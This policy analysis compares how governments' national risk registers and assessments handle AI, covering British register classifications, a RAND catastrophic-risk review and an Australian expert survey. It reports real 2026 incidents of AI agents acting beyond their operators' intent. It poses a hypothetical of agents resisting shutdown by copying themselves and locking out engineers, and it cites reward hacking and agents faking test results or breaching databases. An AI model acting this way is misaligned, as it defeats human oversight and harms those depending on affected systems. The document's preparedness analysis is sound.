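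This is a good defence of the register as a handbook for emergency planners, but general preparations have limits. A generator with a week's fuel is little help if the grid stays down for a year, and no ordinary food plan would cope with several years of failed harvests. For the worst disasters, a government might need different preparations, such as crops that grow in a colder climate or ways to keep a few essential industries running without imports. Planners who have only considered moderate versions of a disaster will not discover that they need these things.

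The British approach may also struggle with several emergencies at once. In *Are we ready?* (2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee complained in November that resilience plans mostly address one crisis at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, rather than emergencies that happen together or set each other off. The register's linked scenarios partly address this, as does its guide's advice to plan for power and water failing at the same time. However, the committee also found the resilience plans "largely out of date".

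The planners' argument also applies only to the register. Even if local forums should not receive a scenario for human extinction, someone in central government could still study one. The American law on global catastrophic risk suggests a workable division of labour, because it calls for a separate assessment of extreme cases, whether or not a local emergency manager could use them. A separate body could use a longer time horizon and an impact scale with no upper limit, and could publish a range of probabilities where a single figure would be misleading.

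### How four other countries look for new risks

Governments can rank only the risks that someone has proposed. The OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* examines how Ireland, Israel, Korea and the United States identify emerging risks, which it defines as new risks or familiar ones that are changing because conditions have changed. It uses documents, a questionnaire and interviews with officials to compare each government's practices with descriptions of five levels of maturity, from improvised reactions to continuous improvement.

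Korea has the most elaborate system for finding new risks, much of it built after a crowd crush in Seoul's Itaewon district killed 159 people in October 2022. Twice a year, a dedicated centre now brings together researchers, local governments and private experts to go through police and fire reports, news, foreign cases and large datasets. A committee of 20 then selects the risks that deserve further analysis. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see anonymous feedback from their colleagues, and revise their answers over several rounds.

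By October 2024 this process had produced 26 candidates. The OECD's *Country case study* describes several, including fires in electric cars, fires in electric scooters on public transport, inland tornadoes, infections from bacteria in warming seas, and pleasure boat accidents. Slides from a 2025 APEC event also list a "digital blackout". Koreans experienced one in 2022, when a data centre fire cut off the country's most popular messaging service.

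These discoveries are useful, but most concern dangers far smaller than a global catastrophe. Part of the reason is probably that the centre draws on firefighters and police officers, who can readily notice that scooter batteries are catching fire but are poorly placed to spot a danger that has not produced any incidents. Korea does have a category for rare and extreme events, which it calls "black swans", but the OECD found that the committee had not written down its criteria for choosing between risks. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the committee considered a more extreme danger and rejected it, or never discussed one.

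Ireland assesses national risks through two processes. The prime minister's department consults the public and other departments each year about strategic risks. The defence department assesses emergencies every three years, as EU law requires, using a matrix of likelihood and impact. A danger that does not fit the emergency format could still appear in the strategic assessment, which is an advantage over a single list. But the OECD found no regular exercises to test how the government would respond to emerging risks.

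The OECD found that no single office in the US Department of Homeland Security is responsible for a comprehensive risk assessment. The department's agencies use their own methods and update their assessments at different times. They handle familiar threats better than those without precedent or a clear legal authority, and a new risk tends to receive attention only once senior leaders take an interest. The department has begun to address this with a research programme on emerging risks and a pilot project with the think tank RAND.

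Israel was the strongest of the four on most measures. Specialist units in its ministries monitor foreign data continuously. The health ministry's unit, for instance, looks for early signs of infectious disease abroad. The national emergency authority combines the ministries' findings into one document, which binds every ministry once the cabinet approves it. It also supplies common scenarios, so that all ministries plan for the same version of an emergency.

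The hardest cases are risks that belong to no department. In the OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks*, an American official says that leaders "may be reluctant to take on additional responsibilities without corresponding resources". Korea's interior ministry assigns these "grey area" risks to a ministry and can refer the most difficult ones to the centre of government, although the OECD found no process that guarantees this. Ireland has no standard procedure for emerging risks that cross departmental boundaries. Israel goes furthest by requiring ministries to plan for risks that are not explicitly part of their job. In Britain, the risk owner writes the scenario and estimates its likelihood, so nobody would do either for a risk without an owner.

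## Where national risk registers put AI

Since 2023 the British government has included AI in its published assessments of national risk, mostly as a long-term trend that makes other dangers worse. It does not appear to have published a scenario in which an AI system itself causes a national emergency. The gap comes largely from the distinction officials draw between acute risks, such as floods, and chronic ones, such as an ageing population. That distinction works less well for AI because the technology develops over years but can fail within hours.

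### Acute and chronic risks

The UK government's guide to the 2026 register defines acute risks as "discrete, time bound events that require a sudden emergency response". Chronic risks are long-running problems that cause harm gradually. The guide lists AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs.

These definitions classify risks by how long they last and what response they need. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) gives more weight to the response. It describes chronic risks as developing over a longer period "generally, but not always". Governments deal with them by changing strategies, operations or policies, while an acute risk may need an emergency response.

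The two tests usually give the same result, but they give different results for a pandemic. The government expects a new pathogen to greatly increase demand for health and social care for several years, so a pandemic would not be brief. Officials still class it as acute, presumably because the first weeks would be an emergency. The need for an urgent response therefore seems to matter more than a short duration.

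Many subjects appear on both lists, once as a trend and once as an event:

| Chronic risk | Acute risks on the same subject |
|---|---|
| Changes in the nature of terrorism | Attacks in public places; hostage taking |
| Changes in cyber security threats | Cyberattacks on infrastructure |
| Climate change | Heatwaves; floods; wildfires |
| Animal diseases | Outbreaks of foot and mouth disease or bird flu |
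| Use and capability of AI | None in 2023, and none among the additions announced in 2026 |

Classing AI as a chronic risk does not rule out an acute AI scenario. Climate change is also chronic, and officials still score heatwaves. A comparable AI scenario would describe a particular incident, with a start, an estimate of the harm and a department in charge of the response.

### A sudden incident involving AI agents

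Small versions of such an incident took place in the summer of 2026. That September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had all reported incidents. In each case, people gave an agent a task, usually with some details about its environment or rules to follow, and left it to work for hours or days and decide on its own how to do the task.

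In a larger hypothetical case, a company tells a group of AI agents to keep an online service running. When engineers try to shut some of them down, the agents copy themselves onto other firms' servers and lock the engineers out. By the afternoon, hospitals that depend on those servers cannot open patient records.

This is an acute risk on almost any reading, because it starts on a particular day and someone has to respond within hours. Only the "time bound" part is doubtful, since nobody can be sure when the incident has ended if copies of the agents survive on unknown machines. But a new virus raises the same difficulty, and officials still put pandemics on the register.

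It is harder to decide whether the incident is an attack or an accident. British officials judge the likelihood of an attack from the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and the likelihood of an accident from data, models and expert analysis. The imagined case looks like an accident because nobody meant any harm, but the agents actively resist the engineers, as an attacker would.

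The choice also affects how far ahead officials have to assess the risk, which is two years for attacks and five for accidents. Narayan reported that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models had substantially exceeded that trend. At that rate, task length would double almost five times in two years. Over five years it would double twelve times, a roughly four-thousandfold increase. The trend may well not last that long, but an official asked for a five-year likelihood would still be guessing about systems very unlike today's. The government assesses attacks over only two years because such threats change quickly, and that reason applies to AI agents as well.

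Passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand decisions over to AI, is a chronic risk on both tests because it has no clear starting point and the remedy is a change of policy.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, connects the slow and sudden versions of loss of control. It grades loss of control by severity and duration, from a minor deviation to a permanent loss. It also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have acquired the means to do great harm but have not yet done any. A malfunction or a misaligned goal could then set off a disaster.

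On this account, a government needs both lists. Officials who study chronic risks could track how many important systems AI agents can operate and with what permissions, while emergency planners could prepare for when something goes wrong. A government that keeps only the chronic list may notice its exposure growing without having planned how to respond.

### AI in the 2023 register

In his foreword to the 2023 register, Oliver Dowden wrote that technologies such as AI were transforming the world and brought "a number of risks". The register said that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", but its two examples were both slow problems: an increase in harmful misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a less competitive economy.

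None of the 89 risks in that edition was an AI scenario. A short box on AI dealt mainly with policy, including the upcoming AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and a promise to create a central team to identify and monitor AI risks. It referred to "uncertainty about [AI's] transformative impact" but did not describe any disaster.

Timing explains much of this. Officials based the 2023 register on a classified assessment they had finished in autumn 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few governments were thinking about AI emergencies then, and officials could only add a few paragraphs to the finished assessment.

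The same edition was the first to leave chronic risks out of the scored list. The 2020 register had included climate change, antimicrobial resistance, and serious and organised crime. Officials removed them to make the register more useful to emergency planners, and promised a separate process for chronic risks. AI therefore entered the register just as officials stopped scoring chronic risks, the category they would put it in. They published the separate analysis in July 2025, almost two years later.

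### What the Chronic Risks Analysis expects of AI

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, produced that analysis together. The UK government explains that scoring by probability works less well for systemic, enduring problems. For each of the 26 risks, officials instead reviewed the current evidence, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risk might affect others. The analysis describes what might happen, but not how likely it is or whether AI is a bigger danger than other risks on the list, such as plant pests.

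The entry on AI concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. It begins with the worry that progress could outpace safety measures, and then describes a wide range of harms:

- biased decisions, because of bias in the data that developers use to train models
- data poisoning, in which someone inserts harmful data to distort a model's output
- convincing disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse material
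- more sophisticated cyberattacks, including by people who previously lacked the skill
- the design of biological weapons
- job losses, and lower tax revenue as a result
- greater inequality, higher energy use and more power for a few technology companies

Looking further ahead, officials are uncertain how many jobs AI will displace. They also warn of an arms race, in which countries pursue economic and military advantage and find it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

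The entry mentions neither human extinction nor loss of control. The most extreme possibility it includes is the misuse of AI to design a biological weapon, and it does not estimate how many people such a weapon might kill. The phrase about progress outpacing safety measures could cover systems that escape human oversight, but the officials did not develop that idea. A neighbouring entry, on the dominance of global technology companies, does raise the possibility of "weakening governmental control", but the threat there comes from companies that might relocate unless governments offer low taxes and light regulation.

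The map of connections with other risks has the same limit. It links AI to two acute risks, a cyberattack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, and in both a person uses AI to do harm. It includes no acute risk in which an AI system acts against its operator's wishes.

Officials in the Government Office for Science knew about the more extreme possibilities. The House of Lords Library, drawing partly on a paper the office published in October 2023, notes that some experts argue loss of control could be an existential risk if an AI system gained power over weapons or financial systems. The Chronic Risks Analysis cites an annex to the same paper for a different point, about what AI systems can do. The possibility may have seemed too speculative for a handbook aimed at businesses and emergency planners, or another team may have been expected to deal with it.

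The government gives readers mixed advice on extreme scenarios. It suggests that organisations combine several chronic risks into a scenario and follow the consequences for up to 20 years, and it recommends brainstorming in which "nothing is rejected as too improbable". But it also warns against dwelling on "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and tells workshop leaders to steer the discussion back towards the middle. A group that imagined losing control of AI might drop the idea as too dystopian, even though the brainstorming advice would allow it. In the government's own, milder sample scenario, ransomware designed by AI hits firms that cannot find enough cyber security staff.

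### Warnings, and a second register

In July 2025, the government published its entry for AI as a chronic risk. Later that month, RAND Europe published a government-commissioned report on emergency preparedness for loss of control of AI. It treated loss of control as an event to detect, escalate and contain, while the government's main risk documents still classed AI as a gradual risk. The report's recommendations included a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, possible mandatory reporting by AI companies, and fast containment measures.

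Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, raised the risk of losing control of AI in his annual public speech on threats on 16 October 2025. He said MI5 had to consider "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He called this a potential future risk and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". He added that AI might never mean people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

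The warning from the head of MI5 was careful and gave no probability or date. It matters mainly because MI5 usually deals with people who have hostile intentions, and its head was telling the public that a threat to the country might not involve hostile intent.

An MP then asked whether the next National Risk Register would contain loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), the Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February in *Artificial Intelligence* but did not say yes or no. He said that the government kept the register's scenarios under review, and that AI already appeared as a chronic risk in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) and in the Chronic Risks Analysis. He added that the science department had its own AI risk register, which covered national security, defence, the economy and society, and included loss-of-control scenarios.

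The answer shows that officials had thought about loss of control in enough detail to write scenarios, even though the public documents omit it. But hospitals, councils and utilities plan from the National Risk Register, and the departmental register seems to have no public version. If the departmental register contains a scenario in which AI agents disable a hospital's computers, the hospital's managers may never see it.

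On 5 March, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a second question, about what mechanisms coordinated preparedness for loss of control across government. He described the AI Security Institute's research and a funding consortium that was distributing up to £27 million for alignment work, but did not name a committee, an emergency plan or a lead department. In another answer that day, he said the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress with transformative effects on society and national security.

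Research can make an emergency less likely, but the government still has to decide who takes charge when one happens. The minister may have had arrangements he did not want to discuss, but he could have named a lead department without revealing a secret.

### The July 2026 register

The next register appeared on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The government linked these cyberattacks to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register to Parliament, said that AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyberattacks.

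None of the additions the government described is an AI scenario. The accompanying guide still classes AI as a chronic risk and says officials will keep monitoring how it affects the risks already in the register. The 2026 register therefore very probably has no entry for loss of control over AI or for an accident with AI agents. Such an entry could be secret, but secrecy is a weak explanation for its absence, since the head of MI5 had discussed the danger in public and a minister had confirmed that scenarios existed.

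The closest new entry is "digital resilience failure". Officials based it on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers worldwide. They gave it a 5 to 25% chance within five years and the second-highest impact score. Planning for it would help a hospital cope with the imagined AI incident, because staff would need paper records and spare equipment in either case.

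Preparing for an outage like CrowdStrike's would help much less with stopping an AI incident. A faulty update stays the same while engineers work out how to remove it, but AI agents might respond to the engineers, move to other machines or restore what they delete. Technicians might have to disconnect working systems before they fully understand what has happened. A planner who has prepared only for the CrowdStrike outage would probably spend the first hours trying to repair computers when the priority should be to isolate them.

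Officials change the list when circumstances change. The same edition no longer lists disruption to Russian gas supplies, because Britain now depends less on them. But the government published this edition in July, when most of the incidents Narayan later reported were very recent or had not yet happened.

### The British method in Australia

Researchers in Australia have applied the British method to AI. According to The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), 64 experts in AI and governance used it to assess five national-scale AI threats to Australia, including unreliable actions by AI agents that people had come to depend on. The researchers concluded that existing regulators had most AI risks under control, but that general-purpose AI posed risks to national security that current measures did not adequately reduce.

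This was an independent exercise, and its scores are based on expert judgement about events with little history. But it shows that the British method can be applied to AI as long as someone describes a specific event, because "AI", like "weather", is too broad to score.

The Australian government treats AI as a possible cause of emergencies, since its national AI plan puts major AI incidents under the existing national crisis framework. Officials therefore know which procedures they would start with, but not what kind of incident to expect. Australia's approach also suggests that Britain did not have to treat AI only as a chronic risk.

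### Preparing for incidents with AI agents

In October 2026 the British government began planning for AI emergencies. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government said this was because a major incident "could play out quicker and wider" than those that governments are designed to handle. That describes an acute risk, although the guide to the register had listed AI as a chronic risk three months earlier.

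The government is also considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, meaning incidents that almost caused serious harm. Airlines have long used such reports to correct faults before a crash. Officials need evidence to write a scenario for the register, and reports of AI near misses might also provide some before a disaster happens.

Ministers may also strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to deal with the risk that autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. The Prime Minister's Office said in November that the bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The drafting will matter because an AI agent that disrupts a water company while trying to finish an ordinary task has not obviously carried out an "attack", and the company might reasonably conclude that it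 had nothing to report.

The October measures were a beginning, and the government said it would settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would carry them out. They will face some questions that do not arise in flood planning, such as who can order a company to switch off servers that a hospital also uses, and how to confirm that no copies of an agent remain.

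## Assessments that put AI beside other catastrophes

Comparing AI with pandemics or nuclear war requires judging them all in the same way. Researchers tried this for the American government in 2024, reviewing published evidence, but declined to give AI a probability. An Australian charity tried it in 2025 by asking experts for probabilities, and they gave fairly high ones.

### Six hazards over 30 years

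In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years. The department and FEMA asked for help from a research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. According to Pielke, the department published the report around the end of October 2024. The report's conclusions are not necessarily official policy.

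The Act names the other five hazards but covers AI only under emerging technologies, and the department asked RAND to concentrate on AI. The researchers covered synthetic biology, another emerging technology, in their chapter on pandemics. AI has its own chapter because officials chose it from a broad category, so a later edition could probably concentrate on something else without breaking the law.

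Willis and colleagues used only unclassified research, which they found through keyword searches of databases. They did not build new models or survey experts. For each hazard they asked how a catastrophe might happen, what harm it would do, how good the evidence was, whether the risk would change within a decade, and what could reduce it.

The American researchers considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability". The last comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and includes people's health and their control over their surroundings. The researchers reasoned that an event could kill few people and still bring society to a halt. Their lowest category for deaths is "millions or fewer", which would include an event with just over 1,000 deaths, enough for the top score in the British register.

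They also interpreted the Act as covering harms that build up slowly, and gave the spread of AI through critical infrastructure as an example. Under that interpretation, a gradual and permanent loss of human control could count as a global catastrophe even if nobody died.

The researchers had two reasons for not concentrating on probabilities. There is little evidence for estimating the probability of many of the hazards, so they doubted that asking experts would help. They also thought that ranking everything by probability times harm would hide important differences. For example, astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but a nuclear war depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

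### What the American assessment found

| Hazard | Likelihood | Most serious effects | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Damage to ecosystems, then deaths and unstable societies | Good on regional effects, limited on global ones | Constant |
| Asteroid or comet | 300 metres across: about once in 100,000 years; 3 km: once in 10 million years | Global devastation, possibly extinction | Geological record and astronomical observation | Constant or falling |
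| Pandemic | No figure | Mass illness and death; economic and social disruption | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered viruses | Rising |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; more than 4°C below 1% | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Good on temperatures in the near term, weak on tipping points | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Hundreds of millions killed directly, billions indirectly | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
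| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Worsens other catastrophes; could destabilise societies or disempower people | Very little | Rising, by an unknown amount |

The rates for the two natural hazards imply about a 0.2% chance of a supereruption over 30 years and about a three-in-a-million chance of a 3 km asteroid impact over the same period. These are the only two hazards for which Willis and colleagues thought the evidence was good enough to conclude that a global catastrophe is very unlikely.

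Like AI, nuclear war has no usable probability in the assessment, because the figures for it vary so widely. The researchers are also inconsistent about the worst case. In their summary they warn that ecological damage from a nuclear war could lead to human extinction, but in the chapter itself they conclude that existing or foreseeable arsenals are unlikely to cause it. They still kept nuclear war in the assessment, described how one might start, and listed ways to prevent it or limit the damage.

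### Why AI appears mainly as an amplifier

Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as a risk amplifier that makes other risks more likely or more severe, and compared it to "pouring gas on a fire". Unlike an asteroid or a virus, AI has no physical effect of its own.

They describe two ways this could happen. A malicious person could use AI to plan or carry out an attack, or an AI system that people rely on could pursue something other than what they wanted. In a 2017 experiment, researchers rewarded a robot hand whenever a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grab. An AI system that runs something important could satisfy its instructions in a similarly useless way, or a harmful one.

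The researchers also considered the risk that an AI system could falsely warn a president of incoming enemy missiles, and that the president might order retaliation. They thought this much more likely than an AI system launching weapons that nobody meant to fire. A government might also start a war because it wrongly believed AI could help it find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike.

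On pandemics, the researchers worried that AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Their closest example comes from chemistry, where scientists altered a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity and it generated candidate chemical weapons. Making the substance would still take equipment and skill. As an environmental risk, they imagined an AI system that maximises crop production and clears forests faster because its developers didn't include preserving trees in its goals. They also expected AI to help reduce several of these dangers, for instance by speeding up vaccine development.

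Overall, they found "simply inadequate evidence" that AI's effect on other hazards would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

The assessment discussed an AI takeover separately. It found "no compelling evidence" that one could happen within 30 years, and called its likelihood over a century unknowable. It also considered what a very capable AI system would have to do to cause a catastrophe, and described the existing answers as philosophical thought exercises.

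That conclusion has rather thin support. The two works they cite for it are about AI consciousness and whether the "emergent abilities" of language models are a mirage. A system doesn't have to be conscious to resist its operators, and abilities that grow steadily can become as dangerous as abilities that appear suddenly. The researchers also cite a study whose 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, which is within the 30-year period. They treat this as a record of opinion, which is consistent with their doubts about expert estimates. But citing the assessment as proof that a takeover is improbable ignores their warning elsewhere that low confidence in a prediction does not mean the event has a low probability.

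The evidence has also changed since 2024. Since the incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, researchers can study real cases of AI systems exceeding their instructions. These incidents do not show that an AI system could take over a country, but an assessment written today could not fairly describe the evidence in the same way.

The assessment is weakest in its advice on preparing for an AI disaster. For the other five hazards, it lists ways to respond and recover, such as evacuations, food stockpiles and faster development of medicines. For AI, it calls response and recovery "not applicable" because the ways a catastrophe might unfold are too uncertain. This is inconsistent with the rest of its argument. If AI does most of its harm by making wars and pandemics worse, then preparing for those is also preparing for AI. The assessment also argues that civil defence and capable government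 would help in many, possibly all, of these catastrophes.

They suggested more options for prevention, including human oversight of AI decisions in high-risk fields, monitoring of systems after release, the ability to withdraw or change a system that goes wrong, and a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist.

### What followed in Washington

Congress wanted the assessment to lead to preparations. The Act requires a strategy to supplement existing federal emergency plans and protect the health, safety and welfare of civilians in a catastrophe. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security must then test the strategy in a national exercise and revise it. It is unclear whether they have tested or revised it.

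Willis and colleagues recommended plans and strategies for hazards with adequate evidence, and more research and international cooperation on the rest. A government that followed this advice would study AI and discuss it with other countries, but would probably not plan for an AI emergency soon.

The Trump administration then started over. On 18 March 2025 the president signed an order that shifted some responsibility for disasters to states and local governments. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the order called for a national resilience strategy within 90 days. It also gave the national security adviser 240 days, until mid-November 2025, to coordinate a national risk register.

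The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* came out in June 2026, about a year late, and still describes the risk register as something to implement. The administration wants to measure risk through "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The strategy presents AI only as something to build faster and use, including in systems that make the country more resilient.

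But none of RAND's other five hazards appears in the strategy either, so AI's absence is weak evidence that officials considered AI in particular and dismissed it. The dangers the strategy does mention include cyberattacks, wildfires, space weather and foreign control of infrastructure. A demand for realism, taken literally, would still allow for pandemics, which have happened before, and supereruptions, whose frequency geologists can estimate. Officials could much more easily use it to exclude an AI takeover, especially if they relied on the RAND assessment.

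The White House also rejects "all-hazards" planning, in which a government prepares for what many emergencies have in common. It prefers targeted investments with measurable returns. RAND's researchers, by contrast, had recommended giving priority to measures that work against several catastrophes, partly because these offer some protection against a disaster nobody expected.

Parts of the strategy would still support work on extreme risks. The administration wants the federal government to concentrate on events that no state can manage alone, and says that resilience does not mean preparing for "a recurrence of the most recent disaster". An official could quote both passages to argue for including a severe pandemic or a fast-spreading AI incident in the new register.

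### Sixty-four experts in Australia

Good Ancestors is an Australian charity that works on policy for the long-term future and helps organise the campaign Australians for AI Safety. In August 2025 it published the survey in which 64 experts applied the British method to AI. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government, had called for a pause on new rules for high-risk AI until the government worked out which risks existing regulators could handle. Australians for AI Safety presented the survey as that missing analysis in its press release *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

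*Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on cyber security policy by the charity Good Ancestors, sets out the threats and many of the results. An article in The Strategist by the same authors gives further scores.

| Threat | Example | What the experts concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An AI agent claims to have tested a system's security but invented the results | Among the two likeliest threats |
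| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent doing market research breaks into confidential databases | 80% of experts called current government measures inadequate |
| Misuse of open-weight models | Users remove a downloaded model's safeguards and use it for hacking | Among the two likeliest threats; 86% called measures inadequate |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model gives a novice detailed guidance on advanced hacking | 40–50% likely; 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion of damage a year |
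| Loss of control | A system rewrites its own code so that people can no longer understand or control it | 10–20% likely; more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion of damage |

The likelihoods are for harm in Australia over the next five years, and the severity scores are medians. The experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, although they expected loss of control to do more harm if it happened. Multiplying likelihood by deaths could explain this ranking, since a 45% chance of 600 deaths from dangerous capabilities averages 270 deaths, compared with 150 for a 15% chance of 1,000 deaths from loss of control. But the category "more than 1,000 deaths" has no upper limit. If loss of control killed 100,000 people, its average would be 15,000, and it would rank above access to dangerous capabilities.

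Sixty of the 64 experts called the government's measures against loss of control inadequate, the worst result for any of the five threats.

An article in The Strategist by the survey team compared these scores with Britain's and concluded that loss of control was similar to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequences. The two would be in the same square of the British matrix, but the comparison is misleading because the likelihoods refer to events of very different sizes.

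British officials score the likelihood and impact of the same pandemic scenario, but Good Ancestors asked how likely each threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm and, separately, how bad the harm could be. It defined moderate harm as more than nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million of damage, whereas "moderate" in the British register starts at 41 deaths. The 10–20% likelihood therefore includes a loss of control that costs a few companies A$25 million, while the impact score describes harm costing at least A$20 billion. An expert could, without contradiction, give a 15% chance of at least moderate harm and a 1% chance of a disaster as deadly as a pandemic.

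It is also unclear how Good Ancestors recruited its experts. The charity says they had expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law, and the press release mentions "top universities". If the charity relied on its own contacts, or if people who already worried about AI were keener to answer, the scores would be too high. The experts in law or policy may also have had little basis for judging how likely an AI system was to copy itself onto other machines.

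There is reason to be cautious about the scores, because the charity chose the threats and wrote the definitions, then used the results to campaign for an AI safety institute and an Australian AI Act. That does not make the scores wrong. The charity has offered its definitions, scenarios and method to regulators and security agencies, so officials could repeat the exercise with people they chose themselves.

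MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a larger survey, questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method. They gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current trends continue. Good Ancestors' respondents were therefore not unusually pessimistic for people in the field.

The MIT figures are hard to take at face value. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85%. The risks overlap a great deal, so the combined chance would be lower, but experts who score risks one at a time may not notice what their answers imply together. The survey is also the same kind of evidence as Good Ancestors' scores, and a large sample cannot correct a bias that most AI experts share.

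### Whether ordinary methods work for AI

| | RAND, 2024 | Good Ancestors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meet a legal requirement for a federal assessment | Show gaps in Australian AI policy |
| Evidence | Published research | Judgements of 64 experts |
| Period | 30 years | Five years |
| Smallest harm that counts | Significant harm to civilisation worldwide | More than nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million of damage in Australia |
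| Compared with | Five other hazards that the same team assessed | Published British scores |
| Probability for AI | None | 10–20% for loss of control; 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities |

The two results differ mostly because they concern events of different sizes. Willis and colleagues saw no compelling evidence for an AI takeover within 30 years, while the Australian experts gave loss of control a 10–20% chance within five. The RAND report gives the example of Knight Capital, an American firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 through a fault in its new trading software. A loss of that size in Australia would be more than 20 times Good Ancestors' economic threshold, but it would not set back civilisation. Someone could therefore consistently expect an AI accident of this kind before 2030 and doubt that AI will take over the world by 2054.

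These studies give some support to critics who claim that governments cannot assess AI with their ordinary methods. Good Ancestors obtained likelihood and impact scores, but RAND's team thought such numbers would mean little. Better-chosen experts would not have much more history to work from.

Uncertainty about the probability of an AI catastrophe does not justify leaving AI out of an assessment. RAND's team described how AI could contribute to a catastrophe, judged the quality of the evidence and listed countermeasures, without estimating a probability. It had to treat nuclear war in much the same way, and governments still plan for nuclear war even though estimates of its likelihood differ.

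An official could also fix the main fault in the Australian design fairly easily, by describing one specific AI incident and asking experts for both its likelihood and its impact. British risk owners already do this for floods and power cuts. People can also check short-term forecasts. The Australian experts' five-year period ends in August 2030, when anyone will be able to count how many of the five threats have killed more than nine people in Australia or cost the country more than A$20 million.

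## Why advanced AI is left off, and whether the reasons hold

Officials may have good reasons for leaving advanced AI off a list of risks. For example, if a danger is too vague for anyone to prepare for, emergency planners are right to spend their time on floods instead. Other reasons, such as no department wanting the work, explain an omission but don't justify it.

A department that promotes AI might have a selfish motive for keeping it off a list of dangers and still be correct that it does not belong there. Exposing the motive would therefore not settle whether AI should be on the list.

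Governments rarely explain what they leave out. The best evidence of how officials think about extreme risks comes from two studies, one from before the recent advances in AI and one from the summer of 2026.

### What officials have told researchers

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and civil society groups. The researchers began with trusted contacts, who suggested further names. The interviews ran from late 2019 through 2020 and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years.

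Many interviewees doubted existing arrangements. One person who had written AI policy did not know how governments would respond to a large international crisis involving AI. Several interviewees expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, a senior government adviser feared that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had happened, as the United States had done with terrorism after 11 September 2001.

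The interviewees were more hopeful about what one person could achieve. One had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to take some catastrophic risks more seriously. Together they changed a few words in a directive so that a significant amount of money would go to ethics research, although the member had little interest in the subject.

Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that sixteen interviewees are too few to represent policymakers in general. The interviews also ended about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how governments treat unfamiliar dangers than of what officials now think about AI.

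The newer and much larger study, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), surveyed American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work. The team invited 350 people through professional networks and recommendations, and 111 completed the survey. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

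| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10%; most gave a lower figure |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most said below 1% |
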